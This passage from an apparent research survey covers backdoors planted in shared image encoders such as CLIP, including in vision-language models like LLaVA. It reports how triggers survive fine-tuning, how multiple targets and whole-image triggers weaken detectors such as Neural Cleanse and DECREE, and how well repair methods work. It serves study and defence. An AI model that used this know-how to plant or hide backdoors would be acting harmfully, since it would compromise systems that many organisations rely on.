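| Attack and task | Zero-shot | Trained head | Fine-tuned |
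|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder, traffic signs | 99.82% | 99.33% | not tested |
| BadEncoder, everyday objects | 99.96% | 99.81% | not tested |
| BadEncoder, house numbers | 100% | 99.99% | not tested |
| TransTroj, CIFAR-100 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| TransTroj, Caltech 101 | 100% | 100% | 98.85% |
| TransTroj, Caltech 256 | 100% | 100% | 99.11% |

The BadEncoder columns are not an exact comparison, because the zero-shot targets for signs and digits were "stop sign" and "zero" instead of "priority sign" and "one". Still, a backdoor can work even when the classifier is inaccurate. The zero-shot sign classifier classified only 29.84% of ordinary signs correctly, but the trigger worked on 99.82% of signs.

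Zero-shot users are slightly more likely to notice the tampering than users who train a head. On everyday objects, BadEncoder lowered zero-shot accuracy from 94.60% to 92.80%, but accuracy with a trained head fell only from 97.09% to 96.69%. Jia and colleagues point out that the caption vectors stay fixed when the image features shift. A head trained on the shifted features can compensate for some of the change.

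#### What fine-tuning erases

Most backdoors do much worse under fine-tuning than TransTroj did in CLIP. Wang and colleagues compared BadEncoder, TransTroj and NeuBA, which ties its triggers to preset output vectors. They fine-tuned each backdoored model for 20 epochs on each of six tasks. The table gives the final ASRs and the number of images the user trained on. One column is for VGG-11, an older type of image network, and the rest are for ResNet-18.

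| Task | Training images | BadEncoder | BadEncoder, VGG-11 | NeuBA | TransTroj |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 9.81% | 9.64% | 13.74% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 1.12% | 3.81% | 4.62% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | 39,200 | 5.75% | 5.71% | 7.71% | 100% |
| Caltech 256 | about 23,800 | 26.87% | 33.59% | 2.92% | 98.79% |
| Caltech 101 | about 6,900 | 1.04% | 58.99% | 9.85% | 98.68% |
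| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 3,680 | 81.28% | 75.14% | 4.47% | 99.73% |

CIFAR-100 has 100 equally common classes, so a clean classifier would put about 1% of the images in the target class. BadEncoder's rate of 1.12% therefore means the backdoor was gone. On the pet task, the same attack still worked on four images in five.

The amount of fine-tuning may explain part of this. A larger training set means more weight updates in 20 passes, and in VGG-11 the backdoor weakened steadily as the training set grew, after allowing for the 10% that a clean CIFAR-10 classifier would score. ResNet-18 did not follow this pattern, since its backdoor vanished on Caltech 101 but partly survived on the much larger Caltech 256.

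NeuBA's backdoor weakened as training continued. On Caltech 256, Wang and colleagues recorded an ASR of 97.33% after the second pass through the data and 46.32% after the twelfth, so a user who stopped early would have kept nearly all of the backdoor. The comparison with the other two attacks is not quite fair to NeuBA, which probably started from a different version of the network. In the ResNet-18 tests, its clean baseline was 62.56% accurate on Caltech 256, against 82.03% for the others.

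A smaller test by Wang and colleagues gives the best evidence that downstream tasks inherit backdoors differently from the same encoder. They kept "sunflower" as the target and changed only the trigger, then fine-tuned on three tasks that all contain sunflowers.

| Trigger | CIFAR-100 | Caltech 101 | Caltech 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 68.84% | 10.94% | 6.29% |
| Faint stripes | 1.43% | 90.61% | 74.69% |
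| Random noise | 1.54% | 19.64% | 0.84% |
| TransTroj's designed trigger | 100% | 98.68% | 98.79% |

The stripes were harmless in the CIFAR-100 model, but they triggered the backdoor nine times out of ten in the Caltech 101 model. The patch had the opposite pattern and survived best on the task with the most training images. So neither the trigger nor the amount of fine-tuning predicts the outcome by itself. The size of the original pictures might matter too, since those in CIFAR-100 are only 32 × 32 pixels.

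#### Why some backdoors survive

Wang and colleagues attribute TransTroj's durability to the resemblance between its triggered images and the target class, which exists even in the clean encoder. When the user fine-tunes on real sunflowers, the training that keeps sunflowers recognisable also keeps the triggered images near them. Fine-tuning does not preserve the effect of an ordinary white square in this way, because nothing in the user's data looks like it.

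*BadCLIP++* turns a similar idea into a theorem about CLIP. Let ε be a bound on the distance between the centre of the triggered images' features and the centre of the target class, and let m be the distance from the target class to the other classes. If

$$m > \kappa\,\varepsilon$$

then the gradients of the ordinary loss and the backdoor's loss do not oppose each other. The factor κ is at least 1 and measures how unevenly changes to the weights move the features. Under this condition, a small enough step of clean training does not weaken the backdoor, apart from second-order effects. Twenty passes with a new head are far from a small step, so the theorem is at most a partial explanation of Wang and colleagues' results.

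The condition is harder to meet when m is small. If the condition carries over to ordinary fine-tuning, an attacker who planted triggers for several similar speed-limit signs could lose them sooner than one who planted triggers for a truck and a horse, though nobody has tested this.

#### Fine-tuning on different data

Fine-tuning also defeated most of the attacks in a newer comparison. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier attacks designed to take effect after fine-tuning often drop to an ASR of 1% to 3% when the user trains the entire model. The ASR of one of them, Latent Backdoor, falls from 99% when some layers are frozen to 0% when none are. The paper compares its own attack with four others, but TransTroj is not one of them, so these results do not contradict TransTroj's high figures.

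In one test, the attacker prepared the backdoor with satellite pictures from one collection, and the user fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on another. Both collections included the target class, "parking lot". The four earlier attacks had success rates of 5.43% to 25.31%, and the new one reached 94.11%. The shared class name evidently did not help the earlier attacks much when the user's pictures looked different from the attacker's.

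Another of their tests shows that ASR can overstate how well a backdoor works. The task was to tell tissue images with a tumour from those without, and the target label was "no tumor". Latent Backdoor had an ASR of 57.02%. Jin and colleagues also calculated a stricter rate, the share of tumour images that the model classified correctly without the trigger and as "no tumor" with it. That rate was 1.89%, so nearly all of the apparent success came from images that the model would have labelled "no tumor" without the trigger.

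Jin and colleagues show that fine-tuning on clean data can activate a backdoor that was dormant in the released encoder. A user who tests the encoder before fine-tuning it should therefore test the finished model as well.

### Models that use more than the summary vector

The heads described so far receive one feature vector for the whole image. An object detector uses features from many places in the image because it has to locate each object. A driver-assistance company would need a detector to find signs in a street scene, and a backdoor made for classification may not work in the detector.

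In *Pre-trained Trojan Attacks for Visual Recognition*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested whether an object detector inherits a backdoor from its pretrained encoder. They poisoned a ResNet-50 during training on ImageNet, froze it and trained a detector on top. An attack succeeded if the detector drew a box around the trigger and labelled it "banana". Seven existing attacks had success rates between 81.75% and 99.99% in classification, but at most 9.37%, and usually less than 2%, in detection.

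Liu and colleagues' explanation is that these attacks link the target to the trigger together with its background. That is enough for a classifier, which uses the whole picture, but a detector has to recognise the trigger as an object in its own right. Their own attack uses a trigger with the texture of the target class and reached 88.20% on the same detection task. On COCO, a different photo dataset, its ASR was 86.64% to 99.00% for detection across four targets. For segmentation, which marks the exact pixels of each object, it was 88.90% to 99.60%.

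The new attack was weaker on an encoder trained without labels, which is closer to the encoders that organisations share. On Google's SimCLR encoder, its ASR was 98.38% for classification and 37.60% for detection, compared with 73.71% and 0.40% for BadEncoder. Its ASR was 11.86% and 10.40% on two systems that locate cars in three dimensions from a vehicle's camera. When Liu and colleagues let fine-tuning change the later stages of the ResNet-50, the attack's ASR on detection fell from 88.20% to below 20% within six passes through the training data.

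These figures count only false detections of the target class. A trigger that makes a detector miss a real sign or mislabel it would count as a failed attack, so the near-zero results do not prove that the older backdoors leave a detector unharmed.

#### Captions and conversations

Another difference is that vision-language models often take the encoder's internal values for each part of the image. These can be more than 40,000 numbers, where a classifier might use 512, so the attacker has to control far more detail. But the language model can describe anything it recognises, so the attacker no longer has to guess which classes the user will choose.

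*Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* presents BadVision, an attack that makes every triggered image resemble one target picture, such as a cat lying on a carpet. The test models were LLaVA-1.5, which uses a CLIP encoder, and MiniGPT-4, which uses an EVA encoder. Both models keep the encoder frozen. An attack succeeded if the model's caption for a triggered image mentioned the main content of the target picture.

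Across five image datasets, BadVision succeeded every time in LLaVA-1.5 and 98% to 99% of the time in MiniGPT-4. An adapted version of BadEncoder succeeded 99% to 100% of the time in MiniGPT-4, but only 0% to 4% of the time in LLaVA-1.5. It also damaged the CLIP encoder so badly that LLaVA-1.5 performed poorly on ordinary images.

The paper suggests that CLIP has less capacity than EVA and could not learn the backdoor while keeping its normal abilities. Limited capacity can't be the full explanation, because BadVision succeeded in the same CLIP encoder with little loss of ordinary performance. A white square requires larger changes to the weights than BadVision's designed trigger does, and those changes may have been too large for this encoder to keep its normal abilities. If so, the choice of trigger might determine how many pairs a supplier can plant before captions get worse, even if simple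 classifiers still look normal.

BadVision also affected tasks other than captioning. On eight benchmarks, including some for answering questions about pictures, the trigger caused an average relative error of 77.6% in LLaVA-1.5. The backdoor also transferred unchanged from the 7-billion-parameter version to the 13-billion-parameter one, again with an ASR of 100%, because both use the same encoder.

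### One tampered CLIP, several uses

These studies mostly test each attack in the setting its designers had in mind. In *Beyond Native Success*, Xiang, Yang and Jiang (2026) kept finished backdoors fixed and changed only how the downstream system used the tampered model. They reproduced five attacks on a CLIP ViT-B/32 model, froze each tampered copy, and ran their main tests on CIFAR-10. When a trigger could not enter a system, they marked the combination as not applicable rather than as a failure.

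The table gives their main results for image classification and search on a scale from 0 to 1. A clean model would score about 0.1 in the two classification columns, since CIFAR-10 has ten classes.

| Attack | Zero-shot classification | Classifier on frozen features | Image–text retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 0.9998 | 0.9996 | 0.0001 |
| Liang's BadCLIP | 0.9994 | 0.9992 | 0.0001 |
| Contrastive poisoning | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.0001 |
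| ToxicTextCLIP | 0.0971 | not applicable | 0.0009 |
| Bai's BadCLIP | 0.0973 | 1.0000 | 0.0010 |

Xiang and colleagues paired image and text encoders from clean and tampered models to find out which encoder carries a backdoor. BadEncoder's tampered image encoder scored 0.9998 with a clean text encoder, while a clean image encoder with the tampered model's text encoder scored 0.0988, the same as a fully clean model. The image encoder alone therefore carries the backdoor, and any classifier that uses it is at risk.

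Bai's BadCLIP needs both a trigger and a specially learned prompt. It scored 1.0000 with both and about 0.10 with either one missing, so a user who writes ordinary captions would not activate it. Its perfect score on frozen features is weaker evidence than the others in that column, because the audit also lists downstream classification as the test this attack was designed for.

The low scores in the retrieval column are harder to interpret. Zero-shot classification also compares image vectors with text vectors, so a triggered picture that matches the caption for the target class should match it in a search too. A likely reason for the low scores is that a search starting from text leaves little opportunity to introduce an image trigger. Xiang and colleagues list several possible metrics for retrieval but do not say which one the 0.0001 refers to. The picture archive could still be exposed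 if an attacker can upload triggered pictures to it, because those pictures should then turn up in searches for the target.

A backdoor in the text encoder has the reverse effect. Xiang and colleagues built one called BadTextTower, whose trigger is an unusual string of letters. Its success rate was 0.991 when the string appeared in a class caption, but 0.0017 when a system used the image encoder alone. A supplier who releases both encoders could in principle tamper with both, and an organisation that tested only one would miss the backdoor in the other.

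The audit covers one size of CLIP and mostly one small dataset, and each attack has a single target. Xiang and colleagues describe it as representative rather than exhaustive.

### Three pairs that leave one working backdoor

Suppose a supplier plants the three trigger-target pairs from Jia and colleagues' experiment: a white square for "priority sign", a green square for "one" and a purple square for "truck". All three work when the supplier tests the encoder with suitable heads. Three organisations then download the encoder.

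The sign company freezes the encoder and trains a head that recognises the reference image of a priority sign. The resulting classifier inherits the backdoor, and adding the white square might make it label about 93% of the company's signs as priority signs, as in the experiment.

In this example, the mapping company fine-tunes the whole encoder on house numbers, which erases the link between the green square and "one". The model still classifies some triggered photographs as "one", about as often as it would with a clean encoder. Because that digit is so common, an auditor without a clean encoder for comparison might mistake this for a partly working backdoor.

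The archive uses the frozen encoder to sort bird photographs by species. It has no truck class, so the purple square can't produce the attacker's target, though it may still make the head assign most photographs to the same species.

The encoder holds three trigger-target pairs, but only one now produces the error the attacker chose. That number would change, even with the same downloaded file, if the mapping company went back to the frozen encoder or the archive added vehicles to its collection. A clean test result therefore applies only to the finished model that was tested, and another organisation using the same encoder can't rely on it.

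Nobody has tested one multi-target encoder across this mixture of uses. Jia and colleagues tested both of their three-pair encoders only with heads on frozen features, and Wang and colleagues tested their five-pair encoder only after full fine-tuning. The work on zero-shot use, detection, segmentation and vision-language models appears to have used one target per tampered model, so it can't show whether a pair that survives a change of use when it is the only one in the encoder would also survive alongside other pairs.

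## Tests of detection and removal when there are several targets

More targets should make a backdoored encoder easier to screen out and harder to repair. An organisation that finds one working trigger has reason enough to reject the encoder, but a repair has to remove every trigger, because the attacker needs only one that still works.

Suppose an encoder has five triggers, and a method finds each with probability 0.7, independently of the others. Then

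$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - 0.3^5 \approx 0.998 \qquad P(\text{all five}) = 0.7^5 \approx 0.17$$

With a single trigger, both probabilities would be 0.7. To have a 95% chance of finding all five triggers, the method would need about a 99% chance of finding each one.

Detections of the five triggers are probably not independent, because the triggers in one encoder usually come from the same attacker. If all five are faint patterns over the whole image, a detector that looks for small patches will probably miss every one. In the extreme case, a detector finds either all five or none. The probability of finding at least one and the probability of finding all five are then both 0.7, so the extra triggers don't make the backdoor easier to detect. A detector that reports only one trigger per encoder may be excellent for screening, but a single run can never find all five. The number of targets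 can also change the 0.7 detection rate, as it does for one of the best-known detectors.

### Looking for one unusual class

Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, examines a finished classifier. For each class, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the classifier assign all sorts of clean images to that class. Turning any image into a priority sign normally takes a large patch, but a backdoor provides a shortcut, so a small one is enough. Neural Cleanse then compares the patch sizes. If class c needs a patch of size $s_c$ and the median size is $\tilde{s}$, the class gets the score

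$$\frac{|s_c - \tilde{s}|}{1.4826 \cdot \mathrm{median}_k\,|s_k - \tilde{s}|}$$

A class with an unusually small patch and a score above 2 counts as a likely target.

Neural Cleanse's score works only if most classes are clean. If a classifier has ten classes, and one target needs a patch of 20 pixels while the other nine classes need between 80 and 120, evenly spaced, the target's score is 4.2. If five classes are instead targets that need 20 to 28 pixels, and the other five still need 80 to 120, the score of the smallest patch falls to 0.7 because small patches are no longer unusual. Neural Cleanse then finds none of the five backdoors.

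Li, He and colleagues tested four detectors on a ResNet-18 with ten triggers. All four worked well when the triggers shared one target, but less well when the targets were random or depended on the image's true class. For one detector, the patch sizes then varied from class to class with no pattern that revealed the targets. The probability that a detector ranks a backdoored model as more suspicious than a clean one fell by nearly 50% when the target was the next class on the list and by nearly 40% when the targets were random. A drop of 50% leaves an almost perfect detector no better than a coin toss. The number of triggers was the same throughout, so the spread of targets must have caused the drop.

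This kind of masking requires several targets in the same classifier. If an attacker plants one target each for the sign company, the mapping company and the archive, each classifier has only one, and Neural Cleanse should work as designed. But an auditor then has to scan the right classifier. In *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) tampered with an encoder so that its trigger produced the digit one, and trained classifiers for three tasks on it. They scanned each classifier with Neural Cleanse and with ABS, which looks for single neurons that can force a particular output.

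| Classifier | Contains the attacker's target? | Neural Cleanse (threshold 2) | ABS (threshold 0.88) |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | Yes | 2.18 | 1.00 |
| Everyday objects | No | 1.23 | 0.44 |
| Traffic signs | No | 1.49 | 0.36 |

Both methods caught the backdoor in the house-number classifier, though Neural Cleanse did so only narrowly, and both missed it in the other two. The misses are a little surprising, because a trigger that moves every image to one place in feature space should make some class unusually easy to reach on any task. The trigger may have had a weaker effect on those two classifiers, but Feng and colleagues don't report its effect on them.

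This encoder had one target. If it had one for each task, all three classifiers would contain a target, and an auditor would have three chances to find one. A positive result for any one organisation would give the other two a reason to reject the encoder.

### Searching the encoder itself

Feng and colleagues designed their own detector, DECREE, to work without a classifier. It relies on a tampered encoder giving nearly the same feature vector to every image with the trigger. They measured the average cosine similarity among the feature vectors of 1,024 images. Adding the trigger raised the average from 0.24 to 0.99 in a tampered encoder, but only from 0.22 to 0.29 in a clean one.

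DECREE therefore searches for the smallest patch that makes unrelated images look alike to the encoder. Let m be a mask that sets how much of each pixel the pattern t replaces, and write x ⊕ (m, t) for the resulting image. For a batch of N images, the search solves

$$\min_{m,\,t}\ \|m\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p,q} s\big(f'(x_p \oplus (m,t)),\, f'(x_q \oplus (m,t))\big) > 0.99$$

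where ‖m‖₁ is the total size of the mask, f′ the encoder and s cosine similarity. If the patch comes to less than a tenth of the largest possible size, DECREE reports a backdoor. It uses no labels and makes no assumption about the target. It also doesn't need the original training images: on encoders trained on CIFAR-10, it still separated clean from tampered ones when Feng and colleagues gave it pictures from STL10 instead.

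DECREE was tested on 444 encoders, 111 clean and 333 with a backdoor. The encoders were ResNets of three sizes, including versions of CLIP. DECREE detected 330 of the 333 backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged two of the clean ones. On small encoders it took 15 to 20 seconds, whereas just training a classifier for Neural Cleanse to scan took more than an hour.

Each of the 333 backdoored encoders had only one trigger–target pair, and the target was a priority sign, the digit one or a truck. The closest test to one with several targets used CLIP encoders whose trigger pointed to a set of captions sharing a word, such as "a photo of a truck" and "a blurry photo of a truck". The three backdoored encoders that the detector missed were all in this group, and their captions shared the word "one". Feng and colleagues suggest that using several captions makes the features of triggered images less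 concentrated.

Several pairs ought to help DECREE, because its search succeeds if it finds any one of them. However, its similarity threshold of 0.99 is high, and the real trigger in the measured encoder only just reached it, at 0.9904. If extra backdoors loosen the clusters of triggered images, as they did in Struppek and colleagues' text encoder, the original triggers might drop below 0.99. DECREE would then need a larger patch to reach the threshold, and would classify the encoder as clean if the patch were large enough.

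The type of trigger is probably a more serious problem. Feng and colleagues designed DECREE for patch triggers and report that it may fail when the trigger covers the whole image. The five-pair encoder built by Wang and colleagues used whole-image triggers, so DECREE might well miss all five. Some attacks are built to avoid known detectors, so detection rates measured on ordinary attacks probably overstate how reliable detectors are.

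When DECREE succeeds, it returns one patch. That is enough to reject the encoder, but it does not show how many other triggers there are. To repair the encoder, an auditor would have to neutralise the first trigger and search again, without knowing when to stop.

### Repairing a model with ten or a thousand backdoors

Li, He and colleagues also tried to repair their ResNet-18 with five methods, each using 500 clean images. Besides plain fine-tuning, they used fine-pruning, which first deletes neurons that stay inactive on clean images. Neural attention distillation fine-tunes a copy of the model, then trains the original to match the copy's internal activity. Adversarial neuron pruning deletes neurons that are unusually sensitive to small disturbances. The fifth method, Anti-Backdoor Model, uses interactions between triggers. The table gives the remaining ASR, averaged over the ten triggers.

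| Repair method | One shared target | Next class on the list | Random targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.21% | 82.45% | 88.33% |
| Fine-tuning | 79.85% | 70.31% | 86.28% |
| Fine-pruning | 65.09% | 64.26% | 80.07% |
| Neural attention distillation | 30.79% | 53.54% | 62.88% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 9.74% | 67.54% | 79.12% |
| Anti-Backdoor Model | 23.67% | 49.30% | 68.05% |

Adversarial neuron pruning almost eliminated the attack when the triggers shared a target but barely weakened it when the targets were random. The triggers were the same in both cases, so several targets evidently make repair harder than several triggers do. Pruning also lowered ordinary accuracy by about seven to nine points. The table has no matching result for a single trigger, so it can't show how much harder ten triggers are to remove than one.

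The averages also don't show that a repair can work on one trigger and fail on others in the same network. With random targets, adversarial neuron pruning reduced the ASR of the image-warping trigger from 100% to 3.04%, so someone who knew only about that trigger would have thought the repair had succeeded. But the ASR of the trigger that varies from image to image stayed at 100%, and that of the altered checkerboard rose from 39.41% to 83.55%.

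Combining methods may work better. In preliminary tests, Li, He and colleagues used unlearning to expose the backdoor, then applied a repair method. This cut the ASR to 3% or less and kept ordinary accuracy above 90%. They don't report which rule they used to choose the targets in these tests, and the table shows how much the rule can matter.

#### The backdoor with a target for every class

Schneider and colleagues tried four repair methods on their classifier with 1,000 targets. They gave each method about 12,800 clean images, 1% of the training set, and stopped it if ordinary accuracy fell by more than 2%. The largest drop in ASR was from 80.1% to 70.1%, with only two poisoned images per class. When the attacker had poisoned five or eight images per class, no method lowered the ASR by more than one percentage point.

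The ten-point drop came from Neural Cleanse, which can also be used to repair a model. It trains the model to ignore the most suspicious patch it has found. In a model with a separate trigger for each of 1,000 classes, this directly addresses at most one trigger.

Schneider and colleagues then fine-tuned with more clean data to find out how much was needed to remove the backdoor completely. Even the version with two poisoned images per class required about 40% of the clean training set, or 512,466 images, which few users could check by hand.

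There is no matching figure for one target, so the methods' poor results cannot be confidently attributed to the 1,000 targets. Schneider and colleagues note that earlier work had found backdoors in ImageNet classifiers resistant to these methods. In their own tests, the methods did just as badly against 1,000 unrelated triggers, lowering the ASR by at most 2 points.

The 40% figure also doesn't apply directly to encoders. Fine-tuning by ordinary users erased several of Jia and colleagues' backdoors with far fewer images, but those users were training the encoder for a new task and could let its features change. Schneider and colleagues had to keep the classifier accurate on its original 1,000 classes, which is closer to what someone repairing a shared encoder for republication would face.

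### Defences that don't need to find every trigger

Some newer defences try to avoid having to find every trigger by checking or cleaning each incoming image, or by retraining a small part of the model so that it responds only to what is relevant to the task. The number of targets should affect these methods less, but there is little published testing of this.

*BackdoorIDS* checks images while the system is running. It divides an image into 256 squares, covers them one after another in random order and records how the feature vector changes. The vector changes gradually for a clean image, but for a triggered image it hardly changes until enough of the trigger is hidden, then shifts abruptly. If the vectors form more than one cluster, the method flags the image.

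In tests on five tampered encoders, the detection method caught 83% to 97% of triggered images, including 97% of those with a faint pattern over the whole image. It also flagged 17% to 28% of clean images. In the house-number test, 5% of the images had a trigger, and a batch of 1,000 would produce about 48 correct alarms and 165 false ones. Triggered images would probably be much rarer in normal use, so nearly all alarms would be false. If the mapping company discarded every flagged image, the share of clean house numbers it read correctly would fall from 79.11% to 65.69%.

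Each of the five encoders had one target, so these tests don't confirm that the method works on an encoder with several. Four more triggers in the encoder should make little difference, because the method examines one image at a time and looks for a jump rather than a particular class.

CLIPGuard, the method in *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP*, also cleans the image. It covers parts of the image to find the regions that most influence the feature vector, cuts out the suspicious ones and fills the gaps with plausible background. On images of everyday objects, with four older kinds of trigger and one target, it reduced the average ASR from 98.41% to 3.22%. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 90.04% to 83.95%.

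CLIPGuard is the only one of these newer defences with a test that appears to involve several targets. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, it reduced the average ASR from 87.44% to 5.82% in an "All2All" setting, and from 97.46% to 4.87% with one fixed target. The paper doesn't define "All2All", but Li, He and colleagues use it to mean that each image's target is the class after its true one. If the meaning is the same here, one trigger had ten targets in a single task. The result is encouraging, but an encoder with separate triggers for separate organisations would be a different test.

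Cleaning the images does not change the encoder, so every trigger is still in the weights. An organisation that uses the same encoder without CLIPGuard has no protection.

#### Tuning a small part of CLIP

Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning*, keep CLIP's weights fixed and insert sets of trainable numbers, called prompts, into its later layers. The prompts amount to 0.27% of CLIP's parameters. The defender trains them on 16 clean, labelled images per class to classify the images correctly while making the features as different as possible from those the tampered encoder produced. This training keeps features that help with the task and tends to remove others, including the response to a trigger.

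This defence reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to between 0.01% and 2.76% against six attacks on ImageNet, all with "banana" as the target. For the hardest attack, the ASR fell from 99.83% to 2.76%, while CleanCLIP, an older defence that retrains the whole model, reduced it only to 89.70%. Accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed.

The main tests used one target per dataset, so they can't show whether the prompts would suppress five triggers at once. It's plausible that they would, because when Zhang, He and colleagues left all bananas out of the training images, the ASR for the hardest attack was still only 3.39%. The method evidently doesn't need the trigger or examples of the target class.

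The protection partly carried over to other tasks. Prompts trained on ImageNet kept the ASR below 3% on Caltech 101 and Oxford-IIIT Pet, where the targets were "accordion" and "Samoyed". But accuracy on Caltech 101 was three to four points lower than without the defence, because the prompts had discarded some features that this task needed. Organisations that share an encoder would probably each have to train their own prompts, since a repair that suits the sign company may remove details that the archive relies on.

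### When the known trigger no longer works

Most of these tests count a repair as successful if the original trigger stops working. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* questions this standard. It describes a backdoor as a region of feature space that many patterns can reach, not only the attacker's trigger. To test this, the researchers repaired classifiers, then searched for small changes to each image that would push its features in the same direction as the original trigger had.

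After repair with a method called BAN, the original triggers had an attack success rate of 8% to 21% on CIFAR-10, close to chance, but the new patterns still succeeded on 74% to 87% of images. After neural attention distillation, the original triggers succeeded on 7% to 10% of images and the new patterns on 63% to 85%. Even when the defender knew the trigger and trained the model to label triggered images correctly, other patterns often still worked.

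The search produces a separate pattern for each image and requires access to the model, so the patterns are less convenient for an attacker than a white square that works on every image. Most image classifiers, including clean ones, also make mistakes when someone applies a small change computed for a particular image. The main results don't include the same search on clean models, so it is unclear how much of the 74% to 87% comes from the backdoor.

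All the classifiers had a single target class. With several targets, there would presumably be several such regions, and a defender who had neutralised five known triggers might not have removed any of them. The problem is worse in an encoder, because triggered images reach the same region where real priority signs belong. Removing that region would make the encoder useless for recognising priority signs, so a repair has to block every unwanted route to it while still letting images of real priority signs reach it.

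Detection is easier when many patterns activate a backdoor, because a detector can reveal the backdoor by recovering any of them and doesn't need the attacker's exact trigger.

### What an auditor can conclude from a clean result

How much a clean result lowers the risk of a backdoor depends mainly on which attacks the detector can detect. Suppose 100 of 10,000 encoders have backdoors, half with patches and half with whole-image patterns. A detector catches 99% of those with patches, roughly DECREE's rate, but flags only 2% of those with whole-image patterns, the same as its false-alarm rate. About 9,750 encoders pass, and about 50 of them have a backdoor. Passing the test therefore lowers the risk from 1% to about 0.5%, and nearly all of the remaining risk comes from whole-image patterns. A different kind of detector might lower it further, but running the same one again wouldn't help.

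The result would be the same if every tampered encoder had five triggers of one kind, because the detector would nearly always find all five or none. The 0.998 from the start of the section applies only if an auditor's chances of finding each trigger are independent.

A clean result from DECREE makes a small patch with the usual effect unlikely, at least if the encoder resembles those in the test. A clean result from Neural Cleanse is narrower because it applies to one classifier and assumes that few of its classes are targets. Neither result rules out a whole-image trigger or gives an upper limit on the number of pairs.

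A positive result also needs checking, because four out of five of the roughly 250 encoders flagged in the example are clean. The auditor can add the recovered patch to a few hundred varied images and see whether a finished classifier gives nearly all of them the same label. If a small patch does this, replacing the encoder with one from an independent source is safer than repairing it, because replacement also removes any triggers nobody has found.

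## Observations of shared encoders in use

Many organisations use the same few image encoders. It is much harder to find out whether anyone has released a tampered one, because an encoder with a backdoor normally works as well as a clean one.

### A few encoders with millions of downloads

Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, had 2,669,509 public model repositories on 28 February 2026, according to *Learning From the Best* (2026). In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) took the 200 most downloaded models in each week from June 2020 to August 2025. These 2,875 different models, about 0.15% of those on the site, accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. Hugging Face (2026) attributes the same percentage to 200 models, probably by misreading this result.

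Longpre and colleagues found that the larger version of OpenAI's CLIP, ViT-L/14, had 2.1% of all downloads, the fourth-highest share of any model. They counted at most one download per user per day, and only downloads within a year of a model's release.

The table gives raw monthly downloads from OpenAI's two *Model Cards* (for the smaller and larger CLIP), Google's *SigLIP 2 So400m*, Facebook's *dinov2-with-registers-base*, and Hugging Face's listings for CLIP and DINOv3.

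| Encoder | Downloads in a month | Date |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 23.7 million | July 2026 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 28.8 million | April 2026 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 6.4 million | August 2026 |
| SigLIP 2 So400m | 802,000 | August 2026 |
| DINOv3 ViT-L/16 | 502,000 | September 2025 |
| DINOv2 with registers, base size | 142,000 | August 2026 |

These figures are a poor guide to the number of users. Downloads of CLIP ViT-L/14 fell by more than three quarters between April and August, but most of its users are unlikely to have stopped using it in four months. Much of the total probably comes from automated systems that download a new copy every time they run. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a program for running language models, whose routine tests download one small, old model.

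### Copies and models built on top

Published derivatives are another sign of reuse. Renesas' *SigLIP-SO400M* page shows 45 declared fine-tuned versions of that encoder, and openEuler's *Model Card for SigLIP2 SO400M Patch14-384 (IB-Robot)* shows 33 for its successor. The true numbers are probably much higher. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks language models, identifies derivatives by a tag naming the parent model, so it misses any without one. An organisation that trains a small head for its own use also has little reason to publish it.

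Some derivatives depend almost entirely on the original encoder. The satellite-image model *betaearth-dinov3-vitl16* has 304 million parameters, but its developers trained and published only 2.1 million of them. The rest belong to a frozen DINOv3 encoder, which the model loads when it runs.

Vision-language models reuse encoders too. *Vision Encoders in Vision-Language Models*, a survey by Xiao from December 2025, lists 64 such models. Twelve use an encoder from the CLIP family and 17 use one from the SigLIP family. Their developers include Google, Alibaba, Microsoft, Apple, DeepSeek and Nvidia. The navigation system in *Anticipate Before Acting* (2026) uses SigLIP and, like LLaVA, keeps its encoder frozen. Other developers train the encoder further, as Alibaba did for its first Qwen-VL, so some of the 29 models may not contain the original weights.

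Some newer models have no separate image encoder. Google's Gemma 3 used SigLIP as its encoder, but Gemma 4 12B has none. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) compared the 12B model with a larger Gemma 4 that has an encoder, which got somewhat more information from the images. If designs without an encoder became standard, a backdoor in a shared encoder would affect fewer new systems, but a backdoor could still spread when people share the complete model.

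### No known case of a backdoored image encoder

As of December 2026, there appears to be no public report of a deliberately backdoored image encoder in circulation outside research. Researchers have found malicious code in model files and accidental triggers in public training data, but neither is a deliberate backdoor in an encoder.

Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, searched for malicious code by running models and recording what they made the computer do. They scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three sites between late March and early May 2026 and found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. One gave the attacker remote control of the user's computer. It went undetected for three days and was downloaded 108 times in that period.

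Attackers therefore upload harmful models to the site where many organisations get their encoders. But this kind of scan would miss a backdoor in an encoder's weights, because it changes only the feature vectors. File formats that store weights without code, such as SafeTensors, don't protect against it either.

*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) describes an accidental trigger in CC3M, a public collection of captioned images. The trigger involves birthday-cake images that share a caption about number-shaped candles. The researchers recovered a pattern from these images, and it had an attack success rate of 92.38%. The same procedure worked less well for other targets, which suggests that CLIP had learned an unusually strong link between the pattern and the caption.

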